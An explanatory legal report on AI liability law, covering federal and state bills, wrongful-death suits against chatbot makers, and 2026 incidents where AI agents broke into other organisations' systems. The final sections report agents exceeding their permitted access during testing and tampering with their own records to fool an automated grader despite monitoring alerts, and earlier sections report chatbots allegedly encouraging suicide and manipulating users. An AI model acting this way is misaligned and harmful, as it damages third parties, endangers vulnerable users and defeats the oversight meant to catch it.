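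Her hospital costs, lost wages and pain all count as harm. The Act does not address what happens if she was partly to blame, for instance by ignoring the label on the ibuprofen packet. Many states would reduce her damages in proportion to her share of the fault, but a federal court would have to decide whether to do the same.

Now suppose the developer had included the database check and tested it thoroughly, but it failed because she misspelled "warfarin". Her careless-design claim would probably fail. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes might or might not be an adequate warning about drug interactions. She would have a warranty claim if the company had advertised that its chatbot caught dangerous combinations, and she could also argue that the wrong answer was itself a defect.

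### Who may sue, and when

The Act allows suits by individuals, their legal representatives, individuals in class actions, state attorneys general and the US attorney general. All can seek damages, injunctions and their legal costs. Only the US attorney general can seek civil penalties, and the Act does not set their amount.

The Act does not make clear whether companies can sue. One heading refers to "harm to business or consumer", and the Act defines a "claimant" to include corporations, but the clause that creates the right to sue lists individuals. The Supreme Court held in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) that "individual" in another statute meant a human being. If courts read the AI LEAD Act the same way, a shopkeeper who owned her business personally could sue after a cyberattack, but an incorporated shop could not.

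The Act also doesn't let anyone sue before an injury, because each route to liability requires harm to a claimant. SB 1047, by contrast, would have allowed an injunction before anyone was hurt. A broad duty may therefore cover far more harms than a narrow one but become enforceable later.

Claimants have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For children, the four years begin at 18. The sponsors' summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* confirms that the Act applies to any lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. For example, parents who learned in February 2024 that a chatbot had contributed to their child's death would have until February 2028 to sue, later than many states' deadlines for a negligence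 claim.

Applying the duty to past conduct would help families who missed a state filing deadline, but it cannot change how careful developers were. It also exposes developers to strict liability for models they released before any such rule existed. A legislature that mainly wanted better precautions could apply the duty only to later releases.

The Act prohibits developers from using their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability. It overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states give people stronger protection.

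### The duty of care in Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act on March 18, 2026. The nearly 300-page draft contains two separate rules on harm to individuals.

Title I would require chatbot developers to use reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harms to their users, but it does not define harm. A summary in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) describes this as a duty on "AI developers" in general, but Title I itself covers only chatbots and protects only their users. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan an attack, the duty would not cover the victims.

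Title I gives users no right to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would write and enforce rules on minimum safeguards. An agency can penalise a company for breaking such a rule even if no one has been hurt yet, which would not be possible under the AI LEAD Act. State attorneys general could also sue, but the clause authorising them refers to violations by a "covered platform", while the duty applies to a chatbot "developer". A company could use that mismatch to challenge a state's case.

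Title VII copies most of the AI LEAD Act, including its definition of harm, its four routes to liability and its right to sue. It leaves out the clause on earlier harms, so courts would probably apply it only to later conduct. It also drops the clause protecting stronger state laws. But another part of the draft preserves generally applicable law such as negligence, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) concludes that this could leave states considerable room.

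Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft as of March 20, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, and she was still promoting it in an opinion article in late April. The draft combines these duties with copyright rules, audits for political bias and the repeal of Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Brown called the plan an "anti-tech omnibus" in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is Every Bit As Bad* (2025), before the text was public. Legislators who supported the duty of care would have to accept the other provisions or remove them.

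### Two Vermont bills

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to creating oversight and safety standards for developers* (2025), or H.341, contained an even broader duty. It would have required developers of "inherently dangerous" AI systems to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable risks of nine kinds of harm, including physical, financial, reputational and "relational" injury, discrimination, copyright violations and invasions of privacy. The bill treated every generative AI system as inherently dangerous, but it exempted small businesses.

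Consumers could have sued for damages. A separate clause would have banned the sale of a system with foreseeable risks unless the developer reduced them "to the extent possible". That is stricter than reasonable care, because a developer can often make a model slightly safer at enormous expense, and the clause would have required it to do so. H.341 also presumed that a developer had met the standard of care if it complied with the bill. But complying with the bill included meeting that standard, so the presumption would have helped only a developer that had already shown it was careful.

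LegiScan lists H.341 as dead. Its lead sponsor, Representative Monique Priestley, introduced H.792, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), in January 2026. The new bill defines harm almost exactly as the AI LEAD Act does but gives developers more protection. It provides no route to liability for unreasonably dangerous defects. A claimant alleging a design defect must show that a feasible alternative would not have significantly impaired the product's usefulness, and one alleging breach of warranty must have reasonably relied on the warranty. A product is presumed not to be defective if its developer tests it according to industry best practice, reduces and discloses foreseeable risks, and meets several other conditions.

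H.792 would also reduce a plaintiff's damages by their share of the blame. If a jury found the woman who took ibuprofen 30% responsible, her $60,000 would fall to $42,000. The bill was in committee in February, according to BillTrack50's *VT H0792*. It shows that a legislature can cover injuries of every size without adopting strict liability.

### The case for ordinary product rules

Hawley made the main argument for the AI LEAD Act in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child, he said, so "why should AI be treated any differently?" Senator Marsha Blackburn similarly argues in her office's *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that companies selling coffee pots, plane tickets and restaurant meals all owe their customers a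 duty of care.

The comparison works well for physical injuries but is less convincing for the other harms the Act covers, because ordinary product law is narrower. If the toy car breaks without hurting anyone, the parents usually cannot recover damages for the child's distress. Treating AI like other products would therefore justify covering the bleeding caused by the ibuprofen, but supporters need a further reason to cover purely emotional or financial harm. They could argue that a product that talks to people and advises them about money is especially likely to cause those harms.

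Supporters also want to give families a remedy. Durbin previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified that chatbots had harmed their children. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for safer technology, states in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* that consumers currently have "no clear path to accountability". It mentions wrong medical, legal and financial advice as well as the deaths of teenagers. Negligence law already offers a path for physical injuries, but the Act would make it clearer by classifying AI as a product and letting courts infer some defects. Claimants would still face expensive disputes over the design of complex systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) calls proof of a defect "a significant hurdle".

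Third, they argue that the prospect of lawsuits makes companies design safer products before release. Meetali Jain, who runs the Tech Justice Law Project, said product liability encourages companies to consider safety throughout development, not only when something goes wrong. This is plausible where developers can foresee the harm and test for it, as they can with common drug interactions. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* argues that lawsuits are not enough, and points out that Congress also passed safety statutes for cars and consumer products to prevent harm. Blackburn's Title I is closer to that model because it includes FTC rules.

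### Is psychological harm too vague?

The most serious objection to the Act's scope is that it includes emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior". Chatbots influence behaviour all the time, often because users ask them to. A chatbot might persuade one user to stop smoking, another to leave her husband and a third to change his religion. A developer can test whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but it has no obvious way to test whether a jury would consider a user's decision to divorce a distortion. The developer might respond by making its chatbot avoid personal subjects altogether, even with people who have nobody else to ask.

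The phrase "highly offensive to a reasonable person" could apply to everything in that part of the definition, or only to distorted behaviour. On the second reading, even mild distress would count as harm. It is also unclear whether the chatbot's influence or the resulting behaviour has to be offensive.

Supporters can reply that harm alone does not make a developer liable. Suppose a novelist is distressed because a chatbot tells her, accurately, that her plot makes no sense. To win a careless-design claim, she would need to propose a reasonable alternative design, and a chatbot that praised every manuscript would be a worse design. Courts have also long used the phrase "highly offensive" in privacy cases to separate serious intrusions from minor annoyances.

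This reply is persuasive for claims that require proof of carelessness. It is weaker for warranty claims, because a company that advertised its chatbot as "always supportive" might have to defend itself against the novelist. It is also weaker for defect claims, at least until courts decide what makes a conversation unreasonably dangerous.

Congress could solve much of the problem by changing the definition. H.341 counted distorted behaviour only if it caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm to the user or someone else. That test would cover a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to stop eating, but not one that changed a user's politics. Congress could also require emotional distress to be severe, which would still allow a claim by a child who received sexualised messages. Requiring a minimum number of victims would not help, because a jury would find it just as hard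 to decide whether a chatbot had distorted fifty people's behaviour as one person's.

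## Lawsuits over chatbots: harms to one person at a time

Congress has not passed the AI LEAD Act, but people are already suing chatbot companies under existing law. Most cases concern one death or one person's mental breakdown, so each falls far below the thresholds in laws such as SB 53. Courts have decided little so far, and most published details come from complaints, which give only the plaintiffs' side.

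### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024, eight months after her son Sewell's death. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that it held sexualised conversations with him and failed to direct him to help when he mentioned suicide. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to the chatbots' memory, which she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

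Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and violations of Florida's consumer protection law, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, but on May 21, 2025, she let most of it proceed, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). A judge deciding such a motion assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether the law would then allow a claim, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

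She did rule that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google over its alleged role in helping to develop the technology, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center.

The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on terms they did not publish. No jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject.

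### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the Raines' claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. It also describes their allegation, which could be important at trial, that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If this is true, the burden of the precaution, B in Learned Hand's formula, would be fairly small, because OpenAI had already built most of it. OpenAI could answer that B includes more than engineering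 costs, since cutting off a distressed person mid-conversation might itself be dangerous.

OpenAI denied responsibility when it answered the complaint in November 2025. It said that Adam had considered suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards. The company also said that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm.

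In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI in the California state courts under one trial judge, and paused them until that judge was appointed, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the 12 suits. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On December 1, 15 months after the Raines sued, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible.

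### Other private lawsuits

Seven more people or families sued OpenAI on November 6, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the suits concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. In September 2025, Character.AI and Google also faced three new suits over harm to children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025).

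Later suits cover a wider range of injuries. In October 2026, parents sued OpenAI over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The case resembles the ibuprofen example, except that she died and her family is relying on existing law.

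Some claimants never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit concerns whether it contributed to his. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that OpenAI could not get the federal case paused while the state case went ahead.

Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits in April 2026. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026). The closest precedent is probably *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The families need a court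 to impose a similar duty on a company whose customer talked to software, possibly without naming a victim. SB 53 would not have treated the shooting as a catastrophe no matter how many people had died, because a human carried it out with ordinary weapons.

Negligence law is less likely to help a woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 over stalking. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)). Her injuries are distress and damage to her reputation. Negligence law rarely covers such injuries on their own, but the AI LEAD Act would.

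In two of the suits filed in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis, from which they are now recovering. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) describe both physical and emotional harm. If a court saw the psychosis as purely emotional harm, Hill and Works would have a harder case than the family of someone who died.

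### Lawsuits by states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general alleges that the company and Altman knew ChatGPT posed serious risks, hid them from the public and promoted the product anyway, according to *即将上市之际 OpenAI再收传票* (Wang, 2026), a report by China's Xinhua news agency. Later that month, Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company.

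On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI deceptively said its products were safe when they were not. The complaints give examples of ChatGPT encouraging delusions, failing to discourage suicide and violence, and giving dangerous medical advice. They also mention poor tax advice and the collection of children's data.

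A state suing under a consumer protection law can often win a penalty by proving that a company's statements were likely to mislead people. It doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which a family must do and which is the hardest part of the private cases. But penalties normally go to the state, so even a large award might give nothing to the Raines or families like them.

The states also have to identify statements that were false. A court can compare a fairly specific claim, such as that an app suits children aged 12, with what the app does. OpenAI could argue that the vaguer claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" is ordinary advertising that no reasonable person would take literally. As with warranty claims, a company could reduce its risk of liability by promising less.

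The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Laws written to stop false advertising could therefore affect the risks that SB 53 addresses, though a judge may doubt that deception about a chatbot justifies an order about future research.

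According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would work with states on industry-wide policies.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Most of these cases rely on four kinds of claim. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) finds the first three in a suit over the suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin.

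| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company was careless and this caused the injury | Causation; limits on claims for distress alone |
| Design defect | The product's design was unsafe and this caused the injury | A court may decide that a chatbot is not a product |
| Failure to warn | A proper warning would have prevented the injury | The user might have ignored it |
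| Consumer protection | The company misled consumers | Finding a specific false statement |

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", and courts have disagreed over whether social media platforms are products, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In 2023 a California state judge held that they were not, but let users sue for negligence. A federal judge in the same state considered the platforms feature by feature and allowed product liability claims over some features, including weak parental controls.

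The answer affects who has to prove what. Under one of California's tests for a design defect, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps families who know little about how a model works. If the San Francisco court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

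### Causation in suicide

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own decision, which broke the legal connection between someone else's carelessness and the death, but California allows exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court there said that defendants could be liable if their carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide.

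Another California precedent favours OpenAI. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who died by suicide sued a church whose pastors had counselled him. The state's supreme court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer him to a professional. A chatbot company could argue that its duty is no greater than a pastor's. The families' best answer is that the pastors were accused only of failing to help, while ChatGPT allegedly made matters worse.

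Plaintiffs must also show that the person would probably have lived if the company had been more careful. The evidence for this varies by case. OpenAI points to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. Lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If a court accepts those facts, his family can more easily argue that he would have lived without his three months of conversations with ChatGPT.

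Saved conversations give both sides unusually detailed evidence. Jurors may be able to read thousands of the user's messages, whereas jurors in a case about a dangerous drug can't see what the patient was thinking each day. But the messages cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone in despair may talk to it more because he is getting worse, so heavy use before a death does not prove that the use caused the death.

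### Free speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment bars people from suing media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly leads to suicide (George Mason University training slides, 2026). The argument has some support in older cases. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide.

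Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. The critics have a point about the output itself, because people use chatbots to get information and ideas, and a rule that gave chatbots' answers no protection would let a state punish a company for a chatbot's political opinions.

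But protecting speech in general would not necessarily defeat these claims. Osbourne recorded one song for everyone, whereas a chatbot replies to a particular person who may have just said that he wants to die. Some of the alleged defects also have little to do with speech. A company can check a user's age without changing any answer the chatbot gives to adults. The difficult claims involve both design and speech. For example, the Raines say that OpenAI should have built a way to end dangerous conversations, but the software would have to decide which conversations to end based on what was said in them.

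### Terms of service

A company can also rely on the contract users accept when they sign up. OpenAI did so in Raine, and its terms say people use ChatGPT at their own risk. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, a mother testifying as Jane Doe said Character.AI had tried to force her family into private arbitration and limit its liability to $100, because her son had accepted its terms at 15.

Such terms are weaker against children, since California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. They should also have little force against people who never accepted them, such as Suzanne Adams's family or the Tumbler Ridge victims. An adult user like Works is in the weakest position, although courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms they consider grossly unfair. The AI LEAD Act would remove much of this uncertainty by banning terms that waive users' rights.

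### How many lawsuits there are

OpenAI faced around 80 tort and state lawsuits in the United States on October 15, 2026, according to an unofficial count in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The count excludes 29 copyright suits and all suits against other companies. It may be slightly too high, because the blog lists Pennsylvania among the states suing OpenAI but links to a complaint labelled as against Character.AI. Bernard and Hendrix count nine states, including Florida.

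On November 7, 2025, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed eight product liability suits against OpenAI, five against Character.AI and Google, and six defamation suits, one of them against OpenAI. That made nine tort suits against OpenAI, compared with the roughly 80 tort and state suits the same blog counted 11 months later.

Other counts are lower because they cover fewer kinds of lawsuits. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) put the number at about two dozen in July, when claimants' lawyers told Schulman that it could soon reach 50 or more. That figure covers suits alleging that ChatGPT led people to harm themselves, so it would not include the state suits or the stalking case.

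The number of suits also doesn't equal the number of people harmed. The Tumbler Ridge shooting led to seven suits in one day, and the deaths of Adams and Soelberg led to at least two. But a single class action can represent thousands of people, and some families may never discover that a relative was confiding in a chatbot.

### How many users may be at risk

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

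The 1.2 million people in a single week amount to 15,000 for each of the 80 lawsuits ever filed. This comparison is rough because it includes users worldwide but only suits in American courts.

More importantly, these estimates measure exposure, not harm. About one in 20 American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in crisis for unrelated reasons. ChatGPT may have persuaded some of them to call a helpline and made others worse, and the 0.15% figure includes both groups. The estimate also depends on OpenAI's method for detecting rare conversations, which can miss cases and raise false alarms.

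The figures do show that the risk is foreseeable. After publishing them, OpenAI could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect suicidal users, and a court would probably focus on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

### Safety changes after the lawsuits

Both companies changed their products after families sued. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines filed their complaint, and introduced parental controls a month later. In August 2026 it added a version called ChatGPT for Teens. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025 (Psychiatric Times, *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, 2026), 13 months after Garcia sued.

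The timing suggests the lawsuits had some influence, but both companies were also under other pressure. Between September and November 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, parents testified in the Senate, and California passed a law requiring chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. ChatGPT for Teens appeared two months after 42 attorneys general began investigating OpenAI, and in the same month that Meta settled state claims over children's safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts that settlement at $18 billion.

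OpenAI's announcement of new safeguards on the day of the Raine suit is also only weak evidence that the suit caused OpenAI to plan them. OpenAI probably couldn't have planned them in a day, even if it wrote the blog post that quickly. The suit may only have made OpenAI publish its plans sooner or give them more priority.

The changes do not prove that the earlier versions were negligently designed. Courts generally exclude later safety improvements as evidence of negligence, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. But California courts admit such evidence in strict product liability cases. If Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, the Raines may be able to show a jury the safeguards OpenAI added after Adam's death as evidence that a safer design was possible.

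## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026: serious harm below the catastrophic line

Catastrophic-risk laws don't cover the harms in the chatbot lawsuits, both because the harms are too small and because they happen in ways the laws don't list. In 2026, AI agents caused a kind of harm that the laws do list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing, apparently without instructions to do so. As far as the public record shows, none of the break-ins came close to a statutory threshold.

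### Who was affected and what they lost

The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, whose platform more than 18 million developers use to share AI models. According to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), about 700 OpenAI agents broke into its systems between July 10 and 13, extracted files and exposed credentials. The agents were trying to beat a benchmark whose tasks were often impossible (Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI reported its agents' involvement on July 21, the day a US senator introduced a bill on consumer AI agents, according to the law firm DWT (2026).

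Other disclosures followed. The table draws on LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), which summarises a magazine article.

| Developer | Who was affected | What happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
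| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Agents took files and exposed credentials | July 16 |
| OpenAI | A German wiki and RubyGems, a coding platform | Agents used them in May to share test answers | After outside researchers found out |
| OpenAI | Australian government | Agents entered a non-public Medicare portal | September |
| Anthropic | Other organisations, in four cases | Models gained unauthorised access | By late September |
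| Google | Three companies | Models hacked them in May | By late September |
| Meta | One company | A model hacked it | By late September |

At a Senate hearing on September 30, Senator Josh Hawley also cited attacks on the US Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

The extent of the harm from the break-ins is mostly unknown. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the Hugging Face breach, but restricted their access and kept the final say over publication. Their report did not assess the extent of the security compromise. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, but that figure is not an estimate of its losses. LawAI reports that OpenAI's agents also leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users.

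### How far the incidents were from the thresholds

The published accounts describe no deaths or injuries. If Hugging Face lost the full $100 million it asked for, that would be a fifth of SB 1047's $500 million threshold and a tenth of SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The property damage was probably much smaller, because copying a file does not destroy it.

The Hugging Face breach falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mainly because the harm was too small. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes the breach, so a low enough financial threshold would have covered it.

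Small losses can still reveal a large risk. Hundreds of agents worked together for several days to attack a technology company, and many hospitals and water utilities have weaker defences. SB 53 partly accounts for this by requiring developers to report certain deception by a model even if it causes no damage. According to Lopez, the agents tried to tamper with their own records to fool an automated grader. California could argue that this was an attempt to get around OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that a grader only scores a test, and that cheating on a test does not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

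LawAI's explainer on SB 53 concludes that the breach probably did not qualify as a critical safety incident. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI told MIT Technology Review that only the worst and most immediately harmful events will qualify. If that is right, the law could miss the most useful warnings, those that come before anyone is seriously hurt.

SB 1047 might have allowed a penalty despite the small loss if OpenAI had broken its own safety protocol and this had led to the theft of Hugging Face's files.

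### What negligence law offers the victims

Negligence law has no minimum loss. Some parts of a claim would also be easier for Hugging Face to prove than for the families suing over chatbots. OpenAI built the agents, gave them their task and ran them itself, so it could not blame a customer or a criminal. It has also confirmed that its models were involved. To prove causation, Hugging Face would only have to show that the break-in would not have happened if OpenAI had stopped the test or contained it properly, while the family in a suicide case has to show what a person would have done without the chatbot.

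Gabriel Weil told MIT Technology Review that there are plausible grounds for arguing that OpenAI should have contained the agents better and monitored them more. The timeline that Nguyen and colleagues assembled from OpenAI's disclosures supports him:

- On May 26, an OpenAI team noticed prohibited internet access but did not shut the agents down.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
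- On July 5, monitoring systems raised another alert. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the test on July 7.
- On July 10, the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

The most obvious precaution was to keep the test paused after July 5, which did not require OpenAI to invent a new safeguard. In Learned Hand's formula, the burden of that precaution was the delay to the test. Nguyen and colleagues argue for holding the company accountable, and a jury would also hear OpenAI's side. OpenAI has called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", and it could say that the early alerts pointed to trouble inside its own systems, not to an attack on another company. But it was testing how well its agents could hack, so it would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable.

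Recovering damages would be more difficult. Much of Hugging Face's loss may consist of staff time and security work, which a court could treat as purely economic loss. The 53 people whose images leaked may have suffered embarrassment or distress, which negligence law rarely covers on its own.

Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it lacked the resources, according to Newsroom America. The volunteers or small organisations behind a wiki would probably find a lawsuit even harder to afford. A broad duty of care therefore does little for victims who cannot pay to enforce it, unless a public official enforces it for them.

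California sued OpenAI over the breach on November 16. It had earlier demanded information about possible violations of consumer protection law, as had Alabama, Montana and a coalition of 15 other states. MIT Technology Review pointed out that legislators wrote those laws to catch companies that cheat their customers, not companies that lose control of software. Lopez sees the California case as evidence that corporate liability can work when an agent has an identifiable owner, but so far the case shows only that the state could identify a company to sue.

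### Hacking law and the problem of intent

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), seems at first like a better fit. It lets victims of a violation sue, and most claims require at least $5,000 of loss within a year. SB 53's threshold is 200,000 times that amount. The loss can include the cost of investigating an attack and restoring systems, so Hugging Face could recover expenses that it might not recover through a negligence claim.

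But a victim must first prove a violation, which generally requires that someone knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to break into anything. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current law.

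Other lawyers see more room for a case. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The CFAA makes it an offence to recklessly cause damage, but only for a person who intentionally accessed the computer, so the main obstacle remains. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, argues that after several such hacks no company can say it did not know what its models might do. That is a good argument for negligence or recklessness, but a company that knows an agent may someday break into another company does not necessarily know about a particular break-in while it happens.

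Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the Senate that the published reports would read like an indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that employees commit as part of their work. But an AI model is not a legal person, so it can't commit a crime or a tort for which its developer would be liable. Weil described this gap to Bloomberg, warning that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, yet leave nobody liable under existing law. This is consistent with his view that OpenAI may have been negligent, because the victim might have no claim if a careful developer's agent did the same thing.

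The CFAA also bars lawsuits over negligent software design, so even if a court accepted that a developer had violated the statute, a victim could not base the claim on poor design.

### Three proposals based on how the harm happens

Three proposals in Congress would make developers liable for certain acts by their models, even if the harm is not catastrophic. They differ in which acts count, whether the developer must have been careless, and who can enforce the rule.

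Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, according to Targeted News Service. The bill covers hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that both the developers and the operators of agents would face civil and criminal liability. 葉 explains that the bill would impose this liability by amending the CFAA. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both.

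Under the bill, OpenAI's liability would therefore depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, not on what it intended. OpenAI plainly knew that its agents could hack, since it was testing that ability. For civil suits to succeed, the bill would also have to override the CFAA's bar on claims over negligent software design.

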